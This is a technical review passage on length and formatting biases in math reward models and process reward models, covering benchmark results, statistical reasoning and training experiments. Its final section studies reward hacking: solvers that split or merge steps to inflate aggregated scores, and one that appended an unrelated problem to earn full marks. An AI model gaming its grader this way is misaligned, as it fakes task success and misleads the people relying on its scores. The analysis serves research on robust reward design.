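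Of the 36 models in the full results, 26 scored below 50% on Hard in mathematics. Twenty-six also had overall Hard accuracy below 50% across all subjects, but the two groups are not identical.

| Reward model (math only) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 75.5 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
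| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA | 44.1 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average on the whole benchmark, 70.1%. Its Easy and Hard accuracies in mathematics differ by 59 points, so under the simple model above, style determined its choice in more than half of the pairs. The gap for InternLM2-7B is under 9 points.

The Skywork model's overall Hard accuracy of 46.6% overstates how well it resists style in mathematics, where it scored 28.4%. The overall figure is the mean of four subjects. The model also scored 33.9% in chat and 30.7% in code, which implies about 93% in safety. The two answers in a safety comparison differ in whether they refuse a request, which is much easier to detect than an algebra mistake.

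Seven of the 36 models showed the opposite bias in mathematics, doing better on Hard than on Easy. Six of them had a Normal accuracy between 45% and 55%, so they could hardly tell a correct solution from a wrong one in the same style. Their respectable Hard scores came mainly from preferring plainer solutions. The seventh, InternLM2-20B, scored well above chance on all three levels, with scores within 4 points of each other.

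Some preference for short solutions can come from the scoring formula. Several of the models are chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues compute a reward from the probability such a chatbot assigns to a solution, relative to the probability under the reference model it was trained from. When the reference model is unavailable, they use the chatbot's log-probability of the whole solution. This is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, whereas perplexity uses their average. A token's log-probability can't be positive, so adding tokens to the end of a solution can never raise its score.

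The direction of the bias also depends on the subject. In chat, InternLM2-20B scored 92.4% on Easy and 23.7% on Hard, a gap of 69 points, but it had almost no gap in math. Length bias in chat is therefore a poor predictor of how the same reward model will treat a math solution.

### How RewardBench hid the bias

Reward models looked much better on an earlier benchmark. The math subset of *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a human-written reference solution with one wrong answer from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. People tend to skip steps, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human solutions average 218.9 tokens and machine-written ones 407.1.

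A grader could therefore do well on this subset without any mathematical skill, just by choosing the shorter solution, while a grader with the usual length bias would lose points. Formatting may also reveal which solution is correct. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) mentions a known flaw in RewardBench involving results that follow an "# Answer" heading. If such a heading appears mostly in correct solutions, or mostly in incorrect ones, a grader can learn to look for it. According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy on the math subset has saturated at over 95%, and the difference in style may be part of the reason.

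Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a replacement, RewardMATH, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. It uses a machine-written version of the correct solution, which is closer to the wrong solutions in length and number of steps. It compares this version with nine wrong solutions from a range of models, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest. *AceMath* reports that most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

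A fall from 95% to 30% looks like a collapse, but much of it comes from the number of candidates. Guessing gets 50% right with two candidates and 10% with ten. To estimate the effect, suppose that the scores of wrong solutions follow a standard normal distribution and those of correct solutions follow the same distribution shifted up by $\delta$. The chance that the correct solution beats one wrong solution, and the chance that it beats nine, are

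$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-\delta)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

| Accuracy against one wrong solution | Accuracy against nine |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 73% | 30% |
| 95% | 77% |

On these assumptions, a grader with 95% accuracy on pairs would still score 77% with ten candidates. For it to score only 30%, its accuracy on pairs must also have fallen to about 73%. The change in style can explain some of this drop in pair accuracy, but the wrong solutions on RewardMATH may simply be harder to detect.

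In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues varied the two changes separately. They measured how far the scores of 14 reward models drifted from true accuracy when each model picked the best of up to 1,024 solutions, then checked how well different benchmark designs predicted this drift. The table gives the share of variation in drift that each design explained ($r^2$) when MetaMATH-Mistral-7B wrote the solutions.

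| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | One, from GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 |
| Human-written | One, from a random model | 0.25 |
| Machine-written | One, from a random model | 0.82 |
| Machine-written | Nine, from random models | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, three styles | GPT-4o, three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 |

Replacing the human solution with a machine-written one made far more difference than adding eight more wrong solutions. With Llama 3 8B as the solver, the same two changes raised $r^2$ from 0.22 to 0.60 and then to 0.80. With only fourteen reward models, the exact values deserve little weight, but their order is the same for both solvers.

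RM-Bench's design did only moderately well in this comparison. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since it uses three versions of the same solution. RM-Bench is useful for testing whether a grader responds to style, but less useful for choosing a grader for best-of-n selection, where the candidates differ in many other ways.

Rankings also changed between benchmarks. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that a small reward model near the top of RewardBench (Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b) scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that had come last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B came first on RewardMATH and also had the highest average in the math part of RM-Bench, which is reassuring because the two tests are built differently. Most LLM judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH, which is below chance, because they gave every candidate the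 same mark and a tie counts as a failure.

### Newer reward models

All of these scores are from reward models from 2024 or earlier, so they may not describe current ones. Researchers still treat Hard accuracy as an open problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) use RM-Bench to test ways of reducing bias, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods raised Hard accuracy but lowered Easy accuracy.

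In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results for more recent models on JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs of answers to general questions, where people had already chosen the better answer in each pair. To test for length bias, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash lengthen the worse answer and remove any wordiness from the better one. In a separate test, they had it add attractive formatting to the worse answer and remove such formatting from the better one. They then counted how often a grader that had originally chosen the better answer switched to the worse one.

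| Reward model | Switched after change in length (%) | Switched after change in formatting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 31.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2 | 35.2 |

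Formatting caused more switches than length in six of the seven models. This result helps separate the two effects, which is harder to do with RM-Bench because its Markdown versions are also the longest. Correcting a reward model only for length may leave the larger bias in place.

High accuracy offered little protection against length bias. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B both chose the better original answer about 83% of the time, but the first switched its choice more than twice as often when the length changed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes the Skywork model as the leader on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench.

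Zhou and colleagues try to separate bias from inability by looking only at pairs that the grader first got right. For example, they count a judge accepting 7 as the square root of 36 as an error, not a bias. The separation is incomplete, because an unbiased grader that tossed a coin each time would still switch on half of the pairs it first got right.

Counting switches from wrong to right as well helps show how much of the switching is noise. Across all nine kinds of change that Zhou and colleagues tried on reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B switched from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, a net loss of 45 pairs out of 3,004 (1.5 percentage points, p = 0.056). That total includes changes such as added citations and flattery, so it doesn't rule out a real length or formatting bias. But the small net loss suggests that a switch rate of 15% overstates the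 bias in the best reward models.

The filtering may have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues began with 500 pairs for each test and kept only those where, after the rewrite, Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer that humans had originally chosen. This left 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. The filter was meant to remove rewrites that changed which answer was better, but if Gemini 2.5 Pro favours long answers, the filter also removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead other graders.

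The bigger limitation is that the pairs come from HelpSteer3, a general collection of human preferences rather than one specific to mathematics. A model can behave very differently in chat and in mathematics, as InternLM2-20B did.

### How preference data could teach a length bias

The preference for longer conversations that Saito and colleagues found in HH-RLHF may often have been justified, because a longer reply to an everyday question can contain more useful information. The preference becomes a problem when a reward model trained on such choices applies it to mathematics.

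Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the model can find nothing else that predicts their choice. The training loss is then lowest when the longer answer leads by a margin $b$ for which

$$\sigma(b)=0.6,\qquad b=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41.$$

A lead of 0.41 is modest, and it would do no harm if the model recognised an error in the longer solution and deducted a full point for it. But if the model misses the error, nothing offsets the lead, so a 60% tendency in the data becomes a choice the model makes every time. This would explain why style matters so much in mathematics, where errors are hard to spot, and so little in the safety part of RM-Bench.

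Liu and colleagues' results include something close to an experiment on this. Four of their reward models start from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and each learned from 60,000 examples, but the examples came from different datasets. Their accuracies in mathematics were:

| Preference data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.6 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 85.8 | 51.2 | 15.9 |
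| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 88.1 | 50.9 | 13.9 |
| Nectar | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 |

None of the four graders could judge the mathematics much better than chance, so style could easily decide which solution they preferred. The first three datasets record human choices or votes, and the graders trained on them favour elaborate solutions. The grader trained on Nectar, which contains rankings by GPT-4, favours plainer ones.

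There is only one reward model per dataset, and the datasets differ in their questions and in who wrote the answers, as well as in who judged them. The results therefore don't establish that human choices teach a preference for length and GPT-4's rankings teach the reverse. The Nectar grader also favoured elaborate answers in chat, where it scored 74.5% on Easy and 15.9% on Hard, so it did not learn a general preference for shorter answers from the rankings.

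Zhou and colleagues suggest that another cause is pretraining, where graders acquire stylistic preferences before they see any preference data. Pretraining may contribute, but the four Tulu models had the same pretraining and still ended up with opposite biases in mathematics.

Better preference data may also reduce the bias. Zhou and colleagues attribute the steadier judgments of the second-generation Skywork models to larger and more carefully filtered data. Between the older and newer Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the switch rate fell from 22.2% to 15.5% for length and from 46.8% to 20.4% for formatting. Other changes in training could also have contributed.

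## Does writing a step at greater length raise its score?

Two experiments lengthened the steps of solutions without changing the mathematics, and their results disagree. Zheng and colleagues report that process reward models (PRMs) gave the longer versions higher scores, but they publish no figure for the size of the effect. Tiwari and colleagues found almost no change in the scores from the two PRMs they tested. Their result is much better documented, although one of those PRMs probably scored most of the solutions so highly that padding could hardly have raised the scores. Neither group reports separate results for wrong steps, where padding could do the most harm.

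### The two experiments

Zheng and colleagues used duplication and rewriting by DeepSeek to lengthen solutions that three open models had written to competition problems and school word problems. In one solution, a step gives the angle of the point $(0,3)$ in polar coordinates as $\pi/2$ because the point lies on the positive $y$-axis. DeepSeek's version gives the same reason and answer in fuller sentences, while the duplicated version contains the original text twice.

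They scored both versions with the same PRM and plotted score against length. They write that the longer steps consistently scored higher. But the plot covers only DeepSeek's rewrites, and they do not name the PRM. They also do not give the average change or the share of steps whose scores rose, so their claim is consistent with a typical rise of either 0.01 or 0.2.

Tiwari and colleagues built their test set, PRM-BiasBench, from ProcessBench, a public collection of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They had GPT-4o alter the solutions or their questions in eight ways, four of them harmless. In one verbose rewrite, a step that divides both sides of $8x=12$ by 4 grew from 15 words and symbols to 37. GPT-4o then checked that each harmless rewrite kept the same operations and results, led logically to the same conclusion, and changed only the wording.

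The table gives the average change in a solution's score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Less verbose | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
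| Question swapped for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |

The last alteration changes the problem but not the solution. In one case, a man's walk to work becomes 8 miles instead of 3, while the solution still uses 3. Alterations of this kind moved the Qwen PRM's scores 85 times as much as padding did, and the Skywork PRM's 15 times as much.

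Scores fell slightly whether GPT-4o made the solution longer or shorter. If length itself mattered, the two changes should have had opposite effects. The small drops look more like a side effect of rewriting in general. Reber and colleagues dealt with such side effects by comparing two rewrites with each other, and the table allows a rough version of that comparison. The longer rewrites scored the same as the shorter ones with the Qwen PRM and 0.01 higher with the Skywork PRM. Because the averages are rounded to two decimals, neither result is distinguishable from zero difference.

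The spread of the score changes also suggests that padding doesn't consistently raise scores. For both PRMs, the average change after padding is half a standard deviation below zero. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, about 31% of the padded solutions gained and 69% lost.

Some of the other figures are harder to trust. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalised swapped questions, with score changes clustering near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly missed the swap. That is hard to reconcile with their table, where the average change is −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen. For the harmless changes, though, their text, plots and averages are consistent, and the great majority of scores moved by less than 0.1.

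### How much room the scores had to rise

PRM scores run from 0 to 1. The Qwen PRM's scores fell by 0.85 on average after the numbers were changed, so the original solutions averaged at least 0.85. If the padded solutions were made from the same originals, or similar ones, padding could have raised their average by at most 0.15.

The room is even smaller than that suggests, because PRM scores flatten out near the top. Suppose that padding widens the gap between a PRM's outputs for "+" and "−" by 0.5 whatever the step:

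| Gap before padding | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.989 | +0.007 |

The same push raises the score of a doubtful step by 0.12 and that of a confidently accepted step by less than 0.01. A PRM could therefore have a length bias that matters for doubtful steps but barely shows up in a sample of solutions it already accepts.

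This objection is weaker for the Skywork PRM. Its drop of 0.45 shows only that the original scores averaged at least 0.45, so many of them may have had room to rise, yet padding lowered them slightly. The Skywork result is therefore the better evidence against a general length bias, even though its average change is the larger of the two.

ProcessBench records where each solution first goes wrong, so Tiwari and colleagues could have reported the effect of padding separately for correct and flawed solutions. That breakdown would be more informative than the overall average, which can hide a bias that affects only flawed solutions.

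### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The experiments may have used different PRMs. Most of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons involve a PRM they trained on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on automatic labels, which its developers kept only if Monte Carlo continuations and a larger model's check of the reasoning agreed. A PRM trained on one kind of label could well have a length bias that a PRM trained on the other kind lacks.

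However, Zheng and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM when they tested how PRMs choose among solutions. For each problem, the PRM picked one of 16 candidates, eight of them originals and eight lengthened versions. The candidates were the same for every PRM. With Llama 3 70B as the solver, the average lengths of the chosen solutions were:

| PRM | Competition problems | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
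| Math-Shepherd | 458.9 | 268.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 546.6 | 308.2 |
| Trained by Zheng and colleagues | 555.7 | 324.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 595.2 | 284.3 |

On the competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose solutions 30% longer than those Math-Shepherd chose, with about the same share of correct answers (45.0% and 46.4%). This seems to conflict with the near-zero effect that Tiwari and colleagues measured in a PRM of the same name. Part of the discrepancy arises because selection depends only on which solution scores higher. A PRM that scores lengthened copies just 0.001 higher than the originals will still choose the copies, so a strong preference in selection can come from a tiny difference in score.

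The direction of the effect is still hard to explain, because a small average loss from padding should lead the PRM to favour the original. Both results could hold if the PRM favours duplicated steps, which Tiwari and colleagues did not test, or if it picked long originals for reasons unrelated to the padding. Zheng and colleagues don't break down the choices by type of candidate, so their figures can't separate these explanations. The pattern also didn't hold for word-problem solutions by MuggleMath 13B, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose shorter solutions on average than Math-Shepherd did (251.1 against 279.7).

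The plot and the averages both concern paraphrased steps, so duplication cannot explain why they disagree. But paraphrases can differ from the original steps in more than length. In the example that Zheng and colleagues publish, DeepSeek also replaced the dollar signs around the formulas in the first step with a different LaTeX notation. If it did this often, the experiment changed layout along with length. Repeating a step avoids the change in layout, but a PRM's training data may contain few repeated steps, so its score for one could be erratic.

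The plot also differs in showing scores of single steps, while Tiwari and colleagues compare whole solutions, using the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and the last step's score for the Skywork PRM. With the lowest-step rule, a solution's score rises if padding raises every step's score, but it can fall if padding raises only the average. For example, if padding changes step scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.94, 0.79 and 0.97, the average rises by nearly 0.02 but the solution's score falls by 0.01.

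Random changes in step scores also lower the minimum. If two steps both score 0.80, and rewriting moves each up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, the lower of the two will be 0.75 three times out of four. The solution's expected score drops to 0.775, although the average step score is unchanged. The Qwen PRM's loss of 0.01 could therefore occur even with a small average gain per step. A large gain is unlikely, because the solution scores barely moved (their standard deviation was 0.02). For the Skywork PRM, the last step was itself padded, so a general preference for long steps should have raised that step's score.

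Errors in the rewrites could also have produced part of the gain that Zheng and colleagues report. Their manual check of 300 pairs found 14 failures. If, in the worst case, DeepSeek repaired a mistake in every failed pair and each repair raised the score by 0.8, the average rise over all pairs would be about 0.04 even without length bias. That is larger than either padding effect in the other experiment. Some failures will have introduced mistakes and lowered the score instead, but with this failure rate, a rise of a few hundredths would still not be reliable evidence of length bias.

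Failures also accumulate over a solution. If each of eight steps independently has a 4.7% chance of failing, 32% of the lengthened solutions contain at least one altered step.

The check by Tiwari and colleagues errs in the other direction, because their manual review could only remove large effects.

None of these explanations is established. For the two PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested, their averages are stronger evidence than a plot that names no PRM and gives no effect size, and padding a typical solution changes its score little. These results don't rule out a length bias in other PRMs or on doubtful steps, or a style that a PRM overrates but GPT-4o's rewrites didn't produce. In the same paper, a solver trained against a smaller Skywork PRM appears to have found such a style.

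### A judge that under-rates long steps

An LLM judge can also be harsher than human annotators, especially on longer steps. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound. It passed 83.1% of the steps, while the human annotators had passed 91.3%. The gap was 8.2 percentage points overall and about 30 points for steps of more than 200 characters.

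Taken at face value, this is a large bias against long steps. But these are existing steps, not matched rewrites, and GPT-5-mini's strictness also varied with the position and type of the step:

| Group of steps | GPT-5-mini's pass rate minus the humans' (points) |
|---|---|
| First fifth of a solution | +2.7 |
| Last fifth of a solution | −32.2 |
| Inference | −10.8 |
| Verification | −11.9 |
| Computation | −14.6 |
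| Computation, late in a solution | −34.4 |
| Restatement, late in a solution | −43.9 |

Murugaboopathy and colleagues note that later steps are longer and more complex, so a judge that is hard on late steps will also seem hard on long ones. Suppose the judge's gap depended only on a step's position, and was 32 points in the last fifth of a solution and 2 points elsewhere. If 90% of long steps and 17% of short steps fell in the last fifth, the gap would be 29 points for long steps and 7 for short ones, even though length had no effect.

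Such a concentration of long steps would be extreme, so position alone probably doesn't account for the whole 30 points. Step type could account for more. A calculation spread over several lines is long and gives the judge more places to flag an error. But the harshest marks went to late restatements, which only repeat something already known, so length and difficulty seem unlikely to explain those marks.

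Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest two further causes. The judge may grade more harshly as a long solution goes on, or it may score a step partly on how near it is to the final answer rather than on soundness alone. They did not test them separately. A study could isolate the effect of length by comparing long and short steps of the same type at the same position, or by lengthening a step without moving it.

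The paper includes a regression that could in principle separate the effect of length from those of position and type. The coefficient on the logarithm of step length was 0.46 for the human labels and 0.03 for GPT-5-mini's marks. On these figures, doubling a step's length raises the odds that a person calls it sound by 38% ($2^{0.46}\approx1.38$) but hardly changes the odds for GPT-5-mini. The gap for long steps would then come from people judging them more generously.

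However, the regression is doubtful because it also gives a coefficient of +0.04 for the effect of position on GPT-5-mini's marks. That would mean the judge treats early and late steps alike, but the judge's pass rate was only 59.9% in the last fifth of a solution. Until someone resolves that contradiction, the coefficients on length are not a sound basis for either conclusion.

Human annotators labeled each step in PRM800K as correct, neutral or incorrect, and Murugaboopathy and colleagues count neutral steps as unsound. Annotators might have labeled a short step neutral if it made no mistake but added nothing. If they often did, both the human pass rate and the gap between the judge and the humans would rise with length for reasons that have little to do with errors.

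If people preferred longer steps, a PRM trained on their labels could learn the same preference. Zheng and colleagues assume something like this when they say that training labels contain a verbosity bias. Such a bias would fit the behaviour of a PRM trained on PRM800K, but they don't measure it in the labels.

A second experiment in *LUCID* suggests that much of the judge's error came from general strictness. The researchers told GPT-5-mini how its marks had differed from the human ones, overall and by type and position, then had it mark another 1,000 steps. The overall gap shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9. Telling it only that it had been too strict overall worked about as well as listing the types and positions where it went wrong.

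A strict judge fails the steps it is unsure about, and it may be unsure more often about long ones. Its low pass rate for long steps would then come from its strictness rather than from length itself. The effect of the corrective feedback supports this reading, because the feedback changed how readily the judge accepted a step without making it better at finding errors. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, the judge's accuracy was 57.1% before the feedback and 58.3% after, where guessing would give 50%.

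That low accuracy also limits how far the result applies to other graders. A judge that can barely tell sound steps from unsound ones may respond to length differently from a better one.

### Why PRMs accept plausible wrong steps

A verbose wrong step can get a high score without any length bias, because many PRMs give high scores to wrong steps in general. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* compares how well several graders did on correct and incorrect steps in PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement:

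| Grader | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |

The Qwen PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B did not have this problem, but it rejected nearly half of the correct steps.

The paper attributes this leniency to the training data. A solution that ends in failure usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the whole solutions are. PRMs usually learn to predict each label separately, with a loss called cross-entropy. Take a group of steps that a PRM cannot tell apart, 73.1% of them correct. If it gives them all the score $s$, the average loss is

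$$-0.731\log s-0.269\log(1-s),$$

which is lowest at $s=0.731$. With a pass mark of 0.5, the PRM accepts the whole group, including every wrong step in it.

A padded wrong step that scores 0.73 is therefore no evidence that padding helped, since the short version might have scored the same.

The PRISM method trains the Qwen PRM on pairs of steps instead of single steps to reduce the leniency. Each pair contains a correct and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution, and the loss has the same form as the one for reward models.

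PRM800K's labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised the total to roughly 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations, because they come too early. For example, when solving a quadratic equation, giving the final root is wrong as the next step if the simplification that leads to it hasn't been done yet. They also trained on easier pairs before harder ones.

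The PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. The new loss seems to have been essential, because training on the enlarged data with the old loss only lowered the share of wrong steps accepted to 67.0%.

That comparison raises doubt about whether label imbalance explains the leniency. If the run with the old loss used the same pairs, its training data had as many wrong steps as correct ones, yet the model still accepted two thirds of the wrong ones. The Qwen PRM also learned from its developers' own automatic labels, so the proportions in PRM800K don't directly explain its errors. An excess of steps labeled correct is a plausible cause of the leniency, but the experiments give clearer evidence that training on pairs reduces it.

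*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* does not test the effect of length, and its method could introduce a new length bias. If later steps tend to be longer, as Murugaboopathy and colleagues say, then the wrong steps in its training pairs, which are taken from later in a solution, will often be longer than the correct ones. A PRM could then lower its training loss by giving long steps lower scores. Comparing the lengths of the correct and wrong steps in the pairs would show whether this is a risk.

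Accepting wrong work does lasting harm in best-of-n selection, where more sampling does not cure it. The paper proves this for a grader that simply passes or fails each solution. If a fraction $p$ of the solutions are correct, and the grader passes all of those and a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then with many candidates the chance of selecting a correct solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

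If half of the solutions are correct and 20% of the wrong ones pass, the limit is 83%. If padding raised the pass rate for wrong solutions to 40%, the limit would drop to 71%. If the grader rejects all wrong solutions, failing some correct ones doesn't lower the limit, because another correct candidate will eventually pass.

Another explanation for over-credited steps is that PRMs reward consistency more than correctness. Tiwari and colleagues cite *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) for the finding that PRMs often rely on shallow signs of consistency. Their own results for the Qwen PRM fit this. Removing the question lowered its scores by only 0.07, but changing the numbers in the question, so that it contradicted the solution, lowered them by 0.85.

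A grader of this kind might favour some longer steps because they look more complete. Unlike the short version, the verbose version of the division by 4 states the equation $8x=12$ before dividing, which makes the link to the previous step explicit. A PRM that responds to such links could give the verbose version a higher score. Duplicating the short step would add length without adding the link, so reporting the two kinds of lengthening separately would help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for steps that look complete.

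## What happens when a solver is trained against a grader with these biases?

The solver learns whatever raises its score. In training runs on mathematics, solvers have split simple operations into dozens of steps, merged whole solutions into one step, repeated themselves and stopped solving the problems altogether. The formula that turned step scores into a reward often mattered as much as the grader. Accuracy collapsed in many of these runs, but in others it improved, sometimes even when the reward depended only on format and length.

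### How splitting a step changes the score

A reward can favour solutions with many steps even if the PRM has no length bias. Suppose the PRM scores three right steps in a solution at 0.95 each and one wrong step at 0.30. The solver then splits each right step into three, and each piece also scores 0.95.

| Rule | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.15 | 8.85 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.89 |
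| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both versions contain the same mathematics and the same mistake. The sum nearly triples, and further splitting would raise it without limit. The mean and geometric mean rise because the wrong step now carries a tenth of the weight instead of a quarter. The product falls because each extra step multiplies it by 0.95. The minimum doesn't change, and neither would the last step's score. Splitting the same work into more steps can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on the aggregation rule.

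A solver trained on the product of its step scores gains by merging steps. Three correct steps that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.86, but if the solver wrote them as a single step that scored 0.95, the product would be 0.95. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the solver gains by splitting steps instead.

### Solvers that split or merge their steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed both kinds of behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter solver. They first fine-tuned it to mark where each step begins and ends, then trained it on 17,000 problems. The grader was a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes a comment and a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the whole solution.

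For each problem, the solver wrote 16 solutions. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If this advantage is positive, training makes the solution more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

One of the rewards combined the step verdicts with the final verdict. If the PRM accepted $k$ of $n$ steps, and $y$ is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, the reward was

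$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y.$$

The average number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. One problem asks for the sum of the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The solver took 19 steps at iteration 80 of training and 39 at iteration 270. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, but the later one converts the two numbers to base 10 in nine steps instead of two. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

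The gain from splitting was small. If the PRM rejects one step in each version, going from 19 steps to 39 raises $k/n$ from 18/19 to 38/39 and the reward by only 0.011. However, GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 give the last solution an advantage of 1.73, the same as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would. When all the solutions to a problem receive the same final verdict, a tiny difference in presentation can determine what the solver learns. A bias that looks negligible in a test on existing solutions may therefore have a large effect in training.

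Another reward led the solver to merge its steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, each accepted step earned $1/K$ and each rejected step lost $1/K$. Rahman and colleagues explain the merging by saying that a single accepted step earns a full point, while the steps of a longer solution earn diluted rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because $K$ rewards of $1/K$ also add up to 1. The method also subtracts the average step reward, here called $m$, from every step before adding the rewards up. If the PRM accepts all $K$ steps, the credit for the first step is therefore proportional to

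$$K\left(\frac1K-m\right)=1-Km.$$

With $m=0.1$, this is 0.9 for a one-step solution, 0.5 for five steps and 0 for ten. The solver learned to put the entire solution in one step when there was no penalty for doing so. The PRM still tried to read such a step as several, but it usually accepted the first part, which was enough to earn the reward.

Another method let a step influence training only if the PRM's verdict on it agreed with the overall result, so that right steps in failed solutions, for example, went unpunished. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept growing, and the PRM judged the longest ones poorly, rejecting few of their steps. This resembles a length bias in the grader, although Rahman and colleagues did not test it on matched rewrites.

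The simplest reward avoided these problems by using only the PRM's final verdict, which gives the solver no direct reason to change its number of steps. It raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a solver trained with a verifier. Some of that lead may be chance, since one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on each of the two benchmarks from AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. But the PRM-trained solver also had higher average accuracy on both over 16 attempts per problem (26.7% against 22.7%, and 22.7% against 15.8%).

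Even this reward needed strict formatting rules. Without them, the solver attempted the problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, when asked how many minutes a walk takes, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The PRM gave the whole response full marks. Training rewards reached their maximum within 50–100 iterations, while benchmark accuracy dropped almost to zero. To prevent this, Rahman and colleagues required exactly one answer and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer.

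### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and propose using the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one is credited with that lowest score, and later steps get nothing. In practice they multiply each step score $r_i$ by a weight,

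$$w_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}},$$

and add up the results. At the setting they use, $T=0.1$, nearly all of the weight falls on the lowest score. Splitting the right steps in the earlier example would move the total only from 0.303 to 0.309.

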